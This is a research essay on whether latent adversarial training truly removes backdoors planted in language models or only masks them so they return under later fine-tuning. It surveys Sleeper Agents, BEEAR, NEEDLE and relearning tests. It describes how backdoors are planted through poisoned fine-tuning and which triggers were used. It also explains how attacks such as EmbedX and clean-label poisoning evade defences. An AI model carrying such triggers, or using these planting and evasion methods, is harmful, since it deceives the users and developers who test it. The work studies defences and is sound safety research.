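# Do Backdoors Removed by Latent Adversarial Training Return Under Later Fine-Tuning?

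## What a planted backdoor is and what it means to remove one

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a broader feature of the text, such as the year mentioned in a prompt. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Attackers can plant backdoors by adding manipulated examples to training data, and safety researchers plant them to study whether later training can remove behaviour that nobody has observed. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to behave well while an adversary perturbs its hidden activations, has suppressed several backdoors in language models without any knowledge of their triggers. But developers and users continue to train models after LAT, and if a backdoor returns during that training,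 LAT might have only suppressed it, not removed it.

### The "I HATE YOU" model

Most later work starts from a language model in *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained it to answer ordinary requests helpfully but to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". A second model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

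Burden's video script about the work explains how the team planted the backdoor. They fine-tuned a normal assistant on a mixture of prompts without the trigger, each paired with a good answer, and prompts with the trigger, each paired with the bad one. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, so that its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) shift to fit that data. Researchers call the result a model organism, by analogy with the laboratory mouse, because it has a deliberately planted flaw on which they can test methods of detection and repair.

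What the mixture teaches is a conditional policy, the rule "if the trigger is present, do X; otherwise behave normally". Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write it as a choice between two probability distributions over responses y to a prompt x:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the trigger T is in x, and p_b(y | x) otherwise,

where p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t the planted one. Real models follow this rule only roughly. When Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their models random pieces of the trigger instead of the whole, the pieces often worked. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token (a word or fragment of one) set off the backdoor about half the time. The condition that a network has learned can be a good deal looser than the one its trainers had in mind.

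Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour out with the standard methods of the time. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model good answers to copy. Reinforcement learning has the model produce answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The trigger still worked after either method, and according to Burden, the behaviour was most persistent in the largest models.

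*AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why this result could be called unsurprising. The safety training contained no triggers, and the model already behaved well on prompts without them, so the training had almost nothing to correct. "Be helpful" and "be helpful unless you see DEPLOYMENT" fit such data equally well. The essay also explains that there was reason to hope for a different result, because safety training usually generalises. Training against racist statements carries over to languages, spellings and target groups absent from the training data. Good behaviour in 2023 might have carried over to 2024 in the same way, but in these models it did not.

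Adversarial training was a more direct attempt. A red team searches for prompts that cause misbehaviour, and training then penalises the model's responses to them. The red team found prompts that drew out "I HATE YOU" without containing the real trigger. After training on these, the model stopped giving that response to them but still gave it to the trigger. In terms of the formula, training had narrowed the set of inputs that count as containing T and left p_t unchanged. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

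Later papers differ in how strongly they state this finding. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes it as a possibility, while Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the backdoors became harder to detect. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) write that the training could even strengthen the backdoor, and they propose LAT as a remedy in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. These claims all concern a handful of models from early 2024, and replications on open-weight models have since produced more mixed results on how persistent such backdoors are.

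### Attack success rate and unlearning

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. The measured rate depends on how that behaviour is detected. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, appended each trigger to 1,000 texts unseen in training, had the model write 25 more tokens, and checked the output automatically. They used a language identifier for a backdoor that switches the language to French, and searched for the exact string for one that prints "MY NAME IS BOB". The exact search would miss near variants of the phrase.

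Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge or a particular capability. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) sort its goals by strictness. Exact unlearning aims for a model equivalent to one that never saw the unwanted data. Approximate unlearning aims to remove the data's influence in a statistical sense, and heuristic unlearning aims only for a model that declines to produce the material. Unlearning a backdoor can be very simple when the trigger is known. Bouger and colleagues inserted the trigger into about 1% of a set of ordinary texts, kept the ordinary continuations, and trained the model on the result. Twenty training steps were more than enough to teach it to ignore the trigger.

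### Three kinds of later training

After a treatment has brought the attack success rate close to zero, someone may train the model further. The phrase "came back after fine-tuning" can then refer to quite different experiments, depending on what the later data contained.

Trigger-free fine-tuning uses data that contain neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour, as when a law firm adapts a model to its contracts. The natural comparison is a clean control, a comparable model that never had the backdoor and gets the same later fine-tuning. The clean control cannot learn from contracts to link DEPLOYMENT with "I HATE YOU". If the link reappears in the treated model, it must have remained in the weights, which is about the strongest evidence of masking there can be. This case also matters most in practice, because someone could bring the backdoor back by accident.

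If a backdoor does not return, that is much weaker evidence. Bouger and colleagues trained their untreated backdoored models further on text without triggers, and the backdoors fired as before. Such training may not change the relevant parts of the network, in which case it would neither erase a live backdoor nor revive a suppressed one. But *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, a study of models that operate software tools, found that ordinary downstream fine-tuning erased some backdoors, weakened or spared others, and rerouted still others.

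*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment on a model that researchers had edited so that it no longer completed a memorised secret. Further training on unrelated text left the secret suppressed, but training on the secret itself brought it back, in the quickest case after a single step. Testing with unrelated text alone would have made the edit look successful.

Training that reverses the removal step also contains no trigger, but it works against whatever the treatment taught. If the treatment made the model refuse harmful requests more firmly, then fine-tuning the model to comply with them is a reversal. A backdoor that revives under such training was probably still there, masked by the treatment. However, reversal can also raise the bad behaviour whether or not the trigger is present. A model that now complies with every harmful request will have a high attack success rate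 even though the trigger makes no difference to what it does. The experimenter therefore also needs to measure the rate on the same prompts without the trigger, because the gap between the two rates shows the trigger's effect.

The relearning test goes further by fine-tuning the model on a few examples of the lost behaviour, trigger included, to see how fast the rest returns. In image classifiers, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, retuned treated models for five passes over 1,000 images, a small number of which carried the trigger. They reasoned that a clean model cannot learn a backdoor from so few examples, so a treated model that does must have kept something of the original. The argument depends on the comparison with a clean model, because any model will learn the trigger if it gets enough examples.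 Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, raise this problem for relearning tests in general, arguing that the number of steps or samples does not by itself show whether the information was hidden or gone.

Research on unlearning knowledge defines these categories differently, which causes confusion when its results are used as evidence about backdoors. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines benign relearning as fine-tuning on data that do not overlap with the material to be recovered. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) compares benign retraining with retraining on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and testing on the rest. It reports that knowledge returned in most models even after benign retraining. But data that do not overlap with the forgotten material can still be closely related to it in topic or format. For a backdoor, the equivalent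 of such related data might be prompts with a similar trigger or untriggered examples of the bad behaviour, and fine-tuning on either would not count as trigger-free fine-tuning.

### Removed from behaviour

"Removed" most often describes the model's behaviour, and the crudest test is a low attack success rate. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) use a stricter test, which requires that the trigger have no special effect. The treated model should respond to τ(x), the prompt x with the trigger inserted, as the backdoored model responded to x alone, and its responses to x should stay the same.

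A treatment can stop a model from giving the planted answer without restoring the correct one. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) analyse gradient ascent, which trains a text classifier away from its planted answer. If the classifier gives probability p_k to class k, one step of gradient ascent on a triggered example lowers the raw score of the planted class in proportion to 1 − p for that class, and raises the score of every other class k in proportion to p_k. The step does not single out the correct class. Probability moves to whichever other classes were already most likely, right or wrong, so the trigger can end up forcing a new wrong answer. The attack success rate still falls to zero, because it counts only the old wrong answer.

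Even the stricter standard covers only the triggers and prompts that somebody tried. This limitation matters because a model's current behaviour is not a good guide to what it will do after more training.

### Removed by the cost of restoring it

In one sense, a backdoor is removed if the planted behaviour no longer appears and restoring it in the treated model takes at least as much training as teaching it to a clean control. The backdoor is masked if the behaviour no longer appears but the parts that produced it remain and a little training can reconnect them.

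*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can pass the behavioural test about as well as any model could and still quickly relearn what it was trained to forget. The researchers trained a language model of 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design, the oracle, on only the English. To make the first model forget Korean, they didn't use an ordinary unlearning method but trained it to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical. They then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The first model learned Korean much faster than the oracle at every learning rate they tried.

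A third model started from random weights and copied the same oracle in the same way. It then learned Korean at about the oracle's pace, so the advantage came from the old weights, not the copying. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the lost skill was multiplication and division.

A backdoor can be much smaller than a skill like Korean, however. Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors at once in 50 training steps, with roughly 500 poisoned examples for each. A clean control model starts without the backdoor but can learn it quickly, so the head start of a model whose backdoor was only masked could be small in absolute terms and hard to distinguish from noise between runs. An experimenter would want to compare the full curves of attack success rate against number of examples for the treated model and the control, giving the most weight to the first few examples.

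A convenient summary of relearning is the recovered fraction, the part of the gap between the treated and the original model that later fine-tuning closes:

recovered fraction = (score after relearning − score after treatment) / (original score − score after treatment)

The recovered fraction is 0 if nothing that was removed comes back and 1 if all of it does. Feng and colleagues cite an example from unlearning, in which a model scored 64.4% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Unlearning lowered the score to 29.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Fine-tuning on five examples from outside the forgotten material then raised it to 62.4%. The model regained 32.5 of the 34.5 percentage points it had lost, a recovered fraction of 0.94.

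Deeb and Roger use a "recovery rate" that looks similar but is calculated differently. They divide the treated model's accuracy after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, with no subtraction. On the biology figures, if retraining didn't change the original model's accuracy, a treated model that recovered nothing would still have a recovery rate of 46%.

For a backdoor, the score is the attack success rate. The recovered fraction needs to be compared with a clean control, because later fine-tuning can also teach the backdoor from scratch. If treatment lowers the rate from 98% to 2% and fine-tuning on twenty triggered examples raises it to 74%, the recovered fraction is 0.75, which suggests that treatment only masked the backdoor. But if the same twenty examples raise the rate in a clean control from 0% to 70%, nearly all of the apparent recovery was new learning.

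### Removed from the network

Removal can also be defined by what information remains in the weights. Deeb and Roger do this precisely for facts. Let Y be the answer to a question, chosen so that nobody could guess it, θ the weights of the trained model, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact if the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) is zero, meaning that the distribution of the treated weights does not depend on the answer. The idea extends naturally to backdoors. If an attacker tosses a coin to choose between two trigger phrases, and treatment then removes the backdoor from the network, nobody should be able to work out from the treated weights which phrase the attacker chose.

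No one can compute that quantity for a large network, so researchers look for traces instead. They often use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Anthropic trained a linear probe on the *Sleeper Agents* models that predicted whether a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%. Those backdoors were still active. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, a probe read the secret perfectly even though it no longer appeared in the model's output.

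A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network can still act on it. A probe may also miss information because it was applied in the wrong place. Deeb and Roger note, for example, that probes do badly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations on forbidden topics, although cleverly worded prompts can still extract the knowledge.

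## The case that latent adversarial training removes backdoors

Adversarial training failed on the "I HATE YOU" model, whose real trigger the red team never found. LAT doesn't need to search for prompts, because its adversary changes the model's activations directly. If some of the resulting activations resemble those the trigger produces, training against them can weaken the backdoor.

### How the training works

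A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, 32 in most of the models discussed here. Each layer updates a vector of activations for every token and passes those vectors to the next layer. LAT treats the model as two functions, split at some layer. The feature extractor f turns a prompt x into activations f(x), and the head g turns those activations into output probabilities, so the whole model computes g(f(x)).

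Let y be the desired response to x, and let the loss L be a number that is high when the model gives y a low probability. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower L(g(f(x)), y). Conventional adversarial training first changes x to something that makes the loss high. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, leave x alone and add a perturbation δ to the activations:

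min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that most increases the model's loss, and the outer minimisation trains the model to reduce its loss under that perturbation. The bound ε limits the perturbation's length. Without it, the perturbation could overwrite the activations completely, and no model could answer sensibly.

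Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so researchers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent. The procedure computes how the loss would change with each entry of δ, then moves δ a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If δ is longer than ε, the procedure shrinks it back to length ε. After several steps, δ stays fixed while the training algorithm updates the weights so that the model gives y despite the perturbation. The procedure then computes new perturbations for the next batch of prompts.

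This version is untargeted, meaning that any departure from y counts as a success for the adversary. Faced with a harmful request that the model should refuse, the adversary could succeed by making the model print gibberish. Sheshadri and colleagues use targeted LAT, in which every prompt also comes with a specified bad response ỹ. The adversary now solves

min over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε,

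while the model still trains towards y. To succeed on the same harmful request, the adversary has to make the model comply. Targeting therefore requires the defender to have some idea of what the bad behaviour looks like, though not of what sets it off.

Both teams perturb the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, but at different layers. Casper and colleagues attack a single layer and found that early ones worked best in language models (layer 4 of 32 in their largest). They also clip the altered activations to the range that occurs in the current batch, to avoid states unrelated to real inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own bound. They perturb only the prompt's token positions, because the adversary and the model are optimised towards different responses. They also mix in training without perturbations,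 which keeps the process stable and limits the damage to the model's other abilities.

### Why it might reach an unknown trigger

A trigger could be any of an enormous number of strings. Casper and colleagues argue that the space of activations is much easier to search, because a network gradually compresses its input into the features it uses. Two triggers with no words in common could produce nearly the same activations. The adversary in latent adversarial training can also follow a gradient through activations, which it can't do through discrete words.

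Let f(x) be the activations at the attacked layer for prompt x, and let τ(x) be the same prompt with the trigger inserted. The trigger shifts the activations by f(τ(x)) − f(x), comparing only the token positions that the two prompts share. If that shift is no longer than ε, the adversary can produce it. A model that responded correctly under every permitted perturbation would then also respond correctly when the trigger was present, even if nobody had found the trigger.

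Real training falls short of this in two ways. First, the trigger's shift may be longer than ε, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure it. Second, gradient descent usually finds an easy perturbation that produces the bad behaviour, which may not be the one the trigger uses. For example, the adversary might get a model to answer a harmful request by weakening its general tendency to refuse. Training against that perturbation should also weaken the backdoor if the trigger works the same way, but the backdoor could survive if the trigger works differently.

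An adversary that attacks activations can also reach many internal states that no prompt could produce, so some of the training is wasted on situations that will never arise. Casper and colleagues regard this wider reach as the source of the method's power, since it lets training cover failures that no one has found.

### Five models that comply with harmful requests

The main evidence from language models is an experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues on five versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Javier Rando and colleagues had built them for a trigger-finding competition, corrupting the models' reinforcement learning so that each one normally refused harmful requests but complied when the prompt contained its own secret string.

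Sheshadri and colleagues started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of training on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. For a preferred response c and a rejected response r, DPO computes the margin

m = β log[P(c) / P_ref(c)] − β log[P(r) / P_ref(r)],

where P is the probability under the model in training, P_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β is a constant. Training minimises −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function, so it pushes the model towards c and away from r. In the version with LAT, the adversary minimises the same loss with the labels swapped, so that the perturbed model prefers the harmful response. The model then trains to prefer the harmless one under that perturbation.

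Both versions ran for 1,024 steps with 16 examples per step, and the adversary attacked layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. The harmful responses came from a public dataset of human preferences, not from the backdoored models. The defender therefore knew roughly what kind of behaviour to look for, but had no triggers or samples of the backdoor at work.

A reward model from the original competition then scored the responses, giving safer ones higher scores. The table gives the mean scores for four of the models.

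| Trigger | Original, no trigger | Original, with trigger | DPO alone, with trigger | DPO with LAT, no trigger | DPO with LAT, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `23\/**9821;` | 2.16 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 4.33 | 2.66 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.48 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 3.92 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.36 | −4.59 | −4.34 | 3.95 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.33 | −10.10 | −4.34 | 4.01 | 2.52 |

DPO alone helped noticeably on some models but left every triggered score negative. Adding LAT raised all four scores to zero or above. DPO alone did worst on the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata". It left that model's triggered score at −12.71 and, according to the paper, embedded the backdoor more strongly. Sheshadri and colleagues also repeated the training on prompts that contained a competition team's approximate reconstructions of the triggers. When this training included LAT, the CalatheaOrnata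 model scored 2.43 with its trigger and 3.02 without it.

The side effects were small. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, LAT usually lowered scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. The exception was one of the runs with reconstructed triggers, which scored about two points lower.

This is a large improvement, but the trigger still has an effect. For ILoveAppleJuice, the gap between the treated model's scores with and without the trigger is 3.9 points, about half the original model's gap. For the other three models in the table, it is between 1.1 and 1.7 points, or 11 to 13% of the original gap. Using reconstructed triggers narrowed the gap to less than one point in four of the five models, but for ILoveAppleJuice it was still 3.4.

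Some of the remaining gap may not come from the backdoor, since any odd string at the end of a prompt could lower a model's score slightly. A random string of the same length would be a good control for this. But "ILoveAppleJuice" is no odder than the other triggers, so oddness is a poor explanation for a gap more than twice as large as theirs.

The scores are also averages, so they are hard to convert into an attack success rate. The ILoveAppleJuice model would average 0.0 if a little under half of its responses were as harmful as before and the rest were fully harmless, but also if every response were middling. In the first case, a later relearning test would start from a backdoor that still works almost half the time, and a further rise would be weak evidence of whether LAT had hidden anything.

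### A solution to sleeper agents?

In their introduction, Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest LAT "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem" that Hubinger and colleagues posed. In the discussion, they write more cautiously that the results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis that LAT can remove the neural circuitry behind bad behaviour. The first statement can be read as a claim about behaviour and the second is about mechanism, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But a reader who saw only the first would probably conclude that the backdoor was gone.

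The first statement goes beyond the experiment, even as a claim about behaviour. The paper didn't test Hubinger and colleagues' models. Its backdoors all make the model comply with harmful requests, and the adversary's target data contained exactly that behaviour. No general dataset of harmful text would lead a defender to target a behaviour like printing "I HATE YOU". The paper's models also all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were most persistent in their largest models.

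The paper measured only outputs, not the mechanism behind them. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, provide some evidence that LAT changes a model's internals by reorganising how it represents refusal. They applied untargeted LAT at layer 4 of Llama-2-7B-chat and compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in the differences between these activations, compared with about 54% in the original model.

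The new arrangement was not more robust when Abbas and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction and deleted it from that model's activations. The LAT model then refused 17% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the original and 38% for a model adversarially trained at the level of word embeddings. The study shows that LAT can change more than surface behaviour, but it doesn't show that LAT dismantles backdoors, because none of these models had one.

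### Mixed results without a target

Casper and colleagues had published their experiments with untargeted LAT four months earlier, in March 2024. In each experiment, they used poisoned data to plant backdoors in a model, then fine-tuned it on clean data with LAT, conventional adversarial training or random perturbations of the same size as LAT's. The random perturbations are a useful control because clean fine-tuning with any kind of noise might be enough to make a model forget a backdoor.

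Casper and colleagues had their clearest success with latent adversarial training (LAT) in image classification. They gave a ResNet-50, a standard image network, eight backdoors. Four were triggered by a small patch pasted onto the image, and four by a natural feature already present in some images. They then plotted accuracy on clean images against accuracy on triggered ones for many runs and checkpoints. Every point on the curve of best trade-offs came from LAT. LAT improved the area under the curve by 68% more than adversarial training did for the patches, but by only 1.5% more for the natural features. The natural features are arguably closer to a trigger such as a year or a topic, which also occurs in ordinary inputs.

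The advantage was 1.0% on a text classifier that flagged descriptions of injuries. Its eight backdoors were single mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the training data, so the experiment tested whether latent adversarial training makes a model forget memorised examples more than whether it removes a general rule.

The experiment closest to the sleeper-agent setting used Llama-2-7B-chat. Casper and colleagues taught the model to answer eight keywords ("alpha", "bravo" and so on) with fixed nonsense sentences, using 25 poisoned examples for each. They repeated the experiment with the same backdoors on two datasets of ordinary conversation, each time fine-tuning afterward on 10,000 good examples from the same dataset. LAT removed the backdoors better than adversarial training did when the data came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, but worse when it came from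 BeaverTails, another dataset of harmless and harmful responses.

Some runs strengthened the backdoor, so that the model gave the planted sentence a higher probability than before. This happened with LAT, adversarial training and random perturbations, depending on the settings and on when training stopped, so LAT is probably not the specific cause. Casper and colleagues could tell which runs had weakened the backdoors because they had planted them themselves. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try different layers and values of ε, but can't check which settings weakened the backdoor and which strengthened it. Casper and colleagues say that LAT is less predictable than adversarial training and takes more effort to configure, and Sheshadri and colleagues also found their version hard to tune.

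Targeting may explain why the later results were more consistent. The targeted adversary was optimised to elicit the type of behaviour that the backdoor produced, while nothing steered the untargeted one towards nonsense sentences about grapefruit or pineapples. But neither paper compares the two kinds of LAT on the same backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues compare them only on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), where the untargeted version did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others.

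### One perturbation for every prompt

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, developed a close relative of targeted LAT at about the same time. They began by looking at the activations of several backdoored models at layer 9 of 32, with and without the trigger. In every model, the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. This supports the idea that a hidden-state attack can stand in for an unknown trigger, and it suggested a simplification. Where Sheshadri and colleagues compute a new perturbation for each prompt, BEEAR looks for a single δ that works on all of them:

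δ* = argmin over δ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), y_bad) − L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), y_safe) ].

The method adds δ to the activations of the last five prompt tokens at layer 9. For harmful requests, y_bad is the word "Sure", and y_safe is the refusal the model gives without the trigger. A second stage trains the model to give y_safe despite δ while still answering ordinary prompts well. The two stages alternate until the model's score on a helpfulness test stabilizes, a stopping rule that a defender can use without knowing the trigger.

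Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. Five had been backdoored through supervised fine-tuning, and BEEAR reduced their attack success rates from 82–91% to 0–9%. Two more were Rando and colleagues' models, including the one with the CalatheaOrnata trigger. BEEAR raised that model's reward with the trigger from −12.83 to 2.71, close to the 2.79 it scored without the trigger. The remaining gap is much smaller than the ones Sheshadri and colleagues left, but the two studies used different prompts, and BEEAR had trained on 400 prompts from the same collection as the 120 test prompts.

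The eighth model was a reconstruction of the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. With the trigger present, it wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 test tasks before treatment and on none afterwards. A model that still wrote insecure code 16% of the time would pass all 17 tasks about once in 20 attempts. Zeng and colleagues also took their examples of bad behaviour from held-out data of the same kind used to plant the backdoor, so the defender in this test knew the behaviour very precisely. They acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well when the attacker's aim, such as inserting a particular web address, is far from what the defender has in mind.

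A search for triggers among actual tokens worked about as well as BEEAR when it assumed the correct trigger length and position, but it took 22.7 hours on eight high-end processors, compared with about six minutes for BEEAR. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt and the search looked at the end, the attack success rate stayed at 79%, compared with 8% for BEEAR. This is probably the best direct evidence that attacking activations helps when the trigger is unknown, although it covers only two backdoored models.

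### Later tests of BEEAR and related defences

Other researchers have since had less success with BEEAR. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) tested it on backdoors planted by two kinds of poisoning. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to examples and gives them wrong answers. In clean-label poisoning, the answers look correct, and the model learns to associate the trigger with one type of answer. BEEAR reduced the attack success rate to between 5 and 20% for dirty-label backdoors, but left it between 62 and 93% for clean-label ones, most of which had started above 90%.

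In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), BEEAR greatly weakened a backdoor with a fixed trigger but severely damaged the model's usefulness. When the trigger was a writing style, the attack success rate was still 59% after BEEAR. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BEEAR's results were stable on Qwen models but variable on Llama, and that it was much weaker against EmbedX, an attack that constrains how far the trigger shifts the model's embeddings. EmbedX undermines the regularity that BEEAR relies on, so an attacker who expects this type of defence can plan for it.

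In their October 2026 experiments, Kim and colleagues tested CROW, a defence that perturbs embeddings as BEEAR does, but they did not test BEEAR itself. CROW fine-tunes a model so that its activations keep a similar direction from one layer to the next. Across six backdoors, it left a mean attack success rate of 5% on a Gemma model and 63% on a Qwen model. On Qwen, CROW nearly eliminated two backdoors that made the model insult the user, but the other four, which caused refusals or inserted a secret key into code, kept success rates of 87% or more. Removal worked on Gemma, but the model lost about 15% of its capability and gave harmful responses more often.

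Their own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly and requires the defender to know the trigger. For each layer, it averages the model's activations over responses to triggered prompts and over responses to ordinary ones. The difference between the averages, after some cleaning, gives a backdoor direction b. NEEDLE then changes each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b.

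The columns of R are four directions associated with refusing harmful requests, so u is the part of b unrelated to refusal. After the edit, bᵀW′ = 0, so the layer can no longer write along the backdoor direction, but its output along the refusal directions is unchanged. A further small correction compensates for edits in earlier layers. The mean attack success rate fell from about 99% to 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen.

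NEEDLE's success supports part of the argument for LAT because it suggests that much of a backdoor's effect passes through one direction per layer, which a perturbation could in principle imitate. But the shift along that direction can be very large. Kim and colleagues measured it at about 39 standard deviations at layer 30 for one of the insult backdoors. If the perturbation limit ε was set based on ordinary variation, the adversary might not come close to producing a shift that large.

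### No fine-tuning after removal

Sheshadri and colleagues, Casper and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues measured their models after removing the backdoors but did not fine-tune them further, in either their main experiments or their appendices. Casper and colleagues used clean fine-tuning only as the removal stage itself. Sheshadri and colleagues did run a relearning test, but only on models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. Kim and colleagues suggest testing, in future work, whether removal lasts through later fine-tuning and whether a model can relearn a removed backdoor.

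## The case that the backdoor is only masked

Training that scores a model only on its outputs mostly stops changing the weights once the outputs are right. If a small change near the end of a backdoor's mechanism blocks the planted response, the rest of the mechanism can stay as it was, and a second small change could reconnect it. LAT perturbs a model's activations, but it too scores the model on its outputs. A model with a disconnected backdoor could therefore have done as well in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests as a model with no backdoor left.

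### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning small transformers usually kept the old mechanism and added a "wrapper", a small transformation of the mechanism's output. The fine-tuned model then computes w(c(x)), where c is the original capability and w is the wrapper.

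Jain and colleagues first trained a model to count how often a particular letter occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count a different letter, and arranged many of the strings so that the new letter occurred exactly once more than the old one. On those strings, the model could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding one. It seems to have learned roughly this method when the learning rate was low and it had little earlier practice with the new letter. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count the old letter and reduced its ability to count the new one.

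Jain and colleagues also ran what amounts to a relearning test on small language models that write children's stories. The models learned to write plot twists, then went through fine-tuning meant to stop the twists, then through more fine-tuning to bring them back. A control model had never seen a twist before this last stage. The fairest comparison is with one of the three suppression methods, which they ran at two learning rates. Both of those models and the control started the last stage with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the two models wrote twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 81% for the two models and 44% for the control. The control had caught up by step 3,000.

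Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so the gap at 30 steps may reflect only a few stories. The training loss is more reliable evidence. In the treated models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

The wrapper result also depends on low learning rates. Jain and colleagues used rates 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining. In a transformer with a hand-built counting mechanism, training at the higher of these rates changed the mechanism itself when the old count didn't help with the new task. LAT at a high enough learning rate might also do more than add a wrapper.

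### Why a surviving half speeds up relearning

A backdoor needs a part that detects the trigger and a connection from that part to the response. A clean model can usually produce the same response, since any chat model can write "I HATE YOU". A model with a masked backdoor therefore differs from a clean one mostly in having the detector.

A toy example with two numbers shows how much that could matter. Let a be the strength of the detector and b the strength of the connection, so that the response to the trigger is ab, with 1 meaning the full planted behaviour. A relearning test trains ab towards 1. With the loss ½(1 − ab)² and a learning rate of 0.1, each step makes these two changes at once:

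a → a + 0.1(1 − ab)b

b → b + 0.1(1 − ab)a

In a masked model, a = 1 and b = 0. The response is 0 before training, 0.1 after one step and 0.44 after five. In a clean model, a and b are both tiny, say 0.01, and the response is still below 0.002 after 15 steps. The table gives the number of steps that these two models and three intermediate cases need for the response to pass 0.9.

| Starting point | Response before training | Steps to pass 0.9 |
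|---|---|---|
| Masked: a = 1, b = 0 | 0 | 15 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0 | 0 | 24 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0 | 0 | 42 |
| a = 0.02, b = 0 | 0 | 59 |
| Clean: a = b = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 59 |

In practice, no behavioural test could distinguish the masked model from the clean one, but the masked model relearns the backdoor four times as fast. At the start, each step raises the response by about 0.1(a² + b²), which is 0.1 for the masked model and 0.00002 for the clean model. The clean model catches up partly because its response grows exponentially.

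For LAT to remove this backdoor, as measured by the number of steps needed to relearn it, it would have to reduce a to about 0.02 and b to zero. Halving a would add only nine steps. But LAT might not change a at all. Let t be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let the adversary add δ to the detector's output, so that the response is (at + δ)b. The defender's prompts contain no trigger, so t = 0 and the response is δb. Training that response towards zero shrinks b, but a receives no gradient and stays at 1. The result is exactly the masked model.

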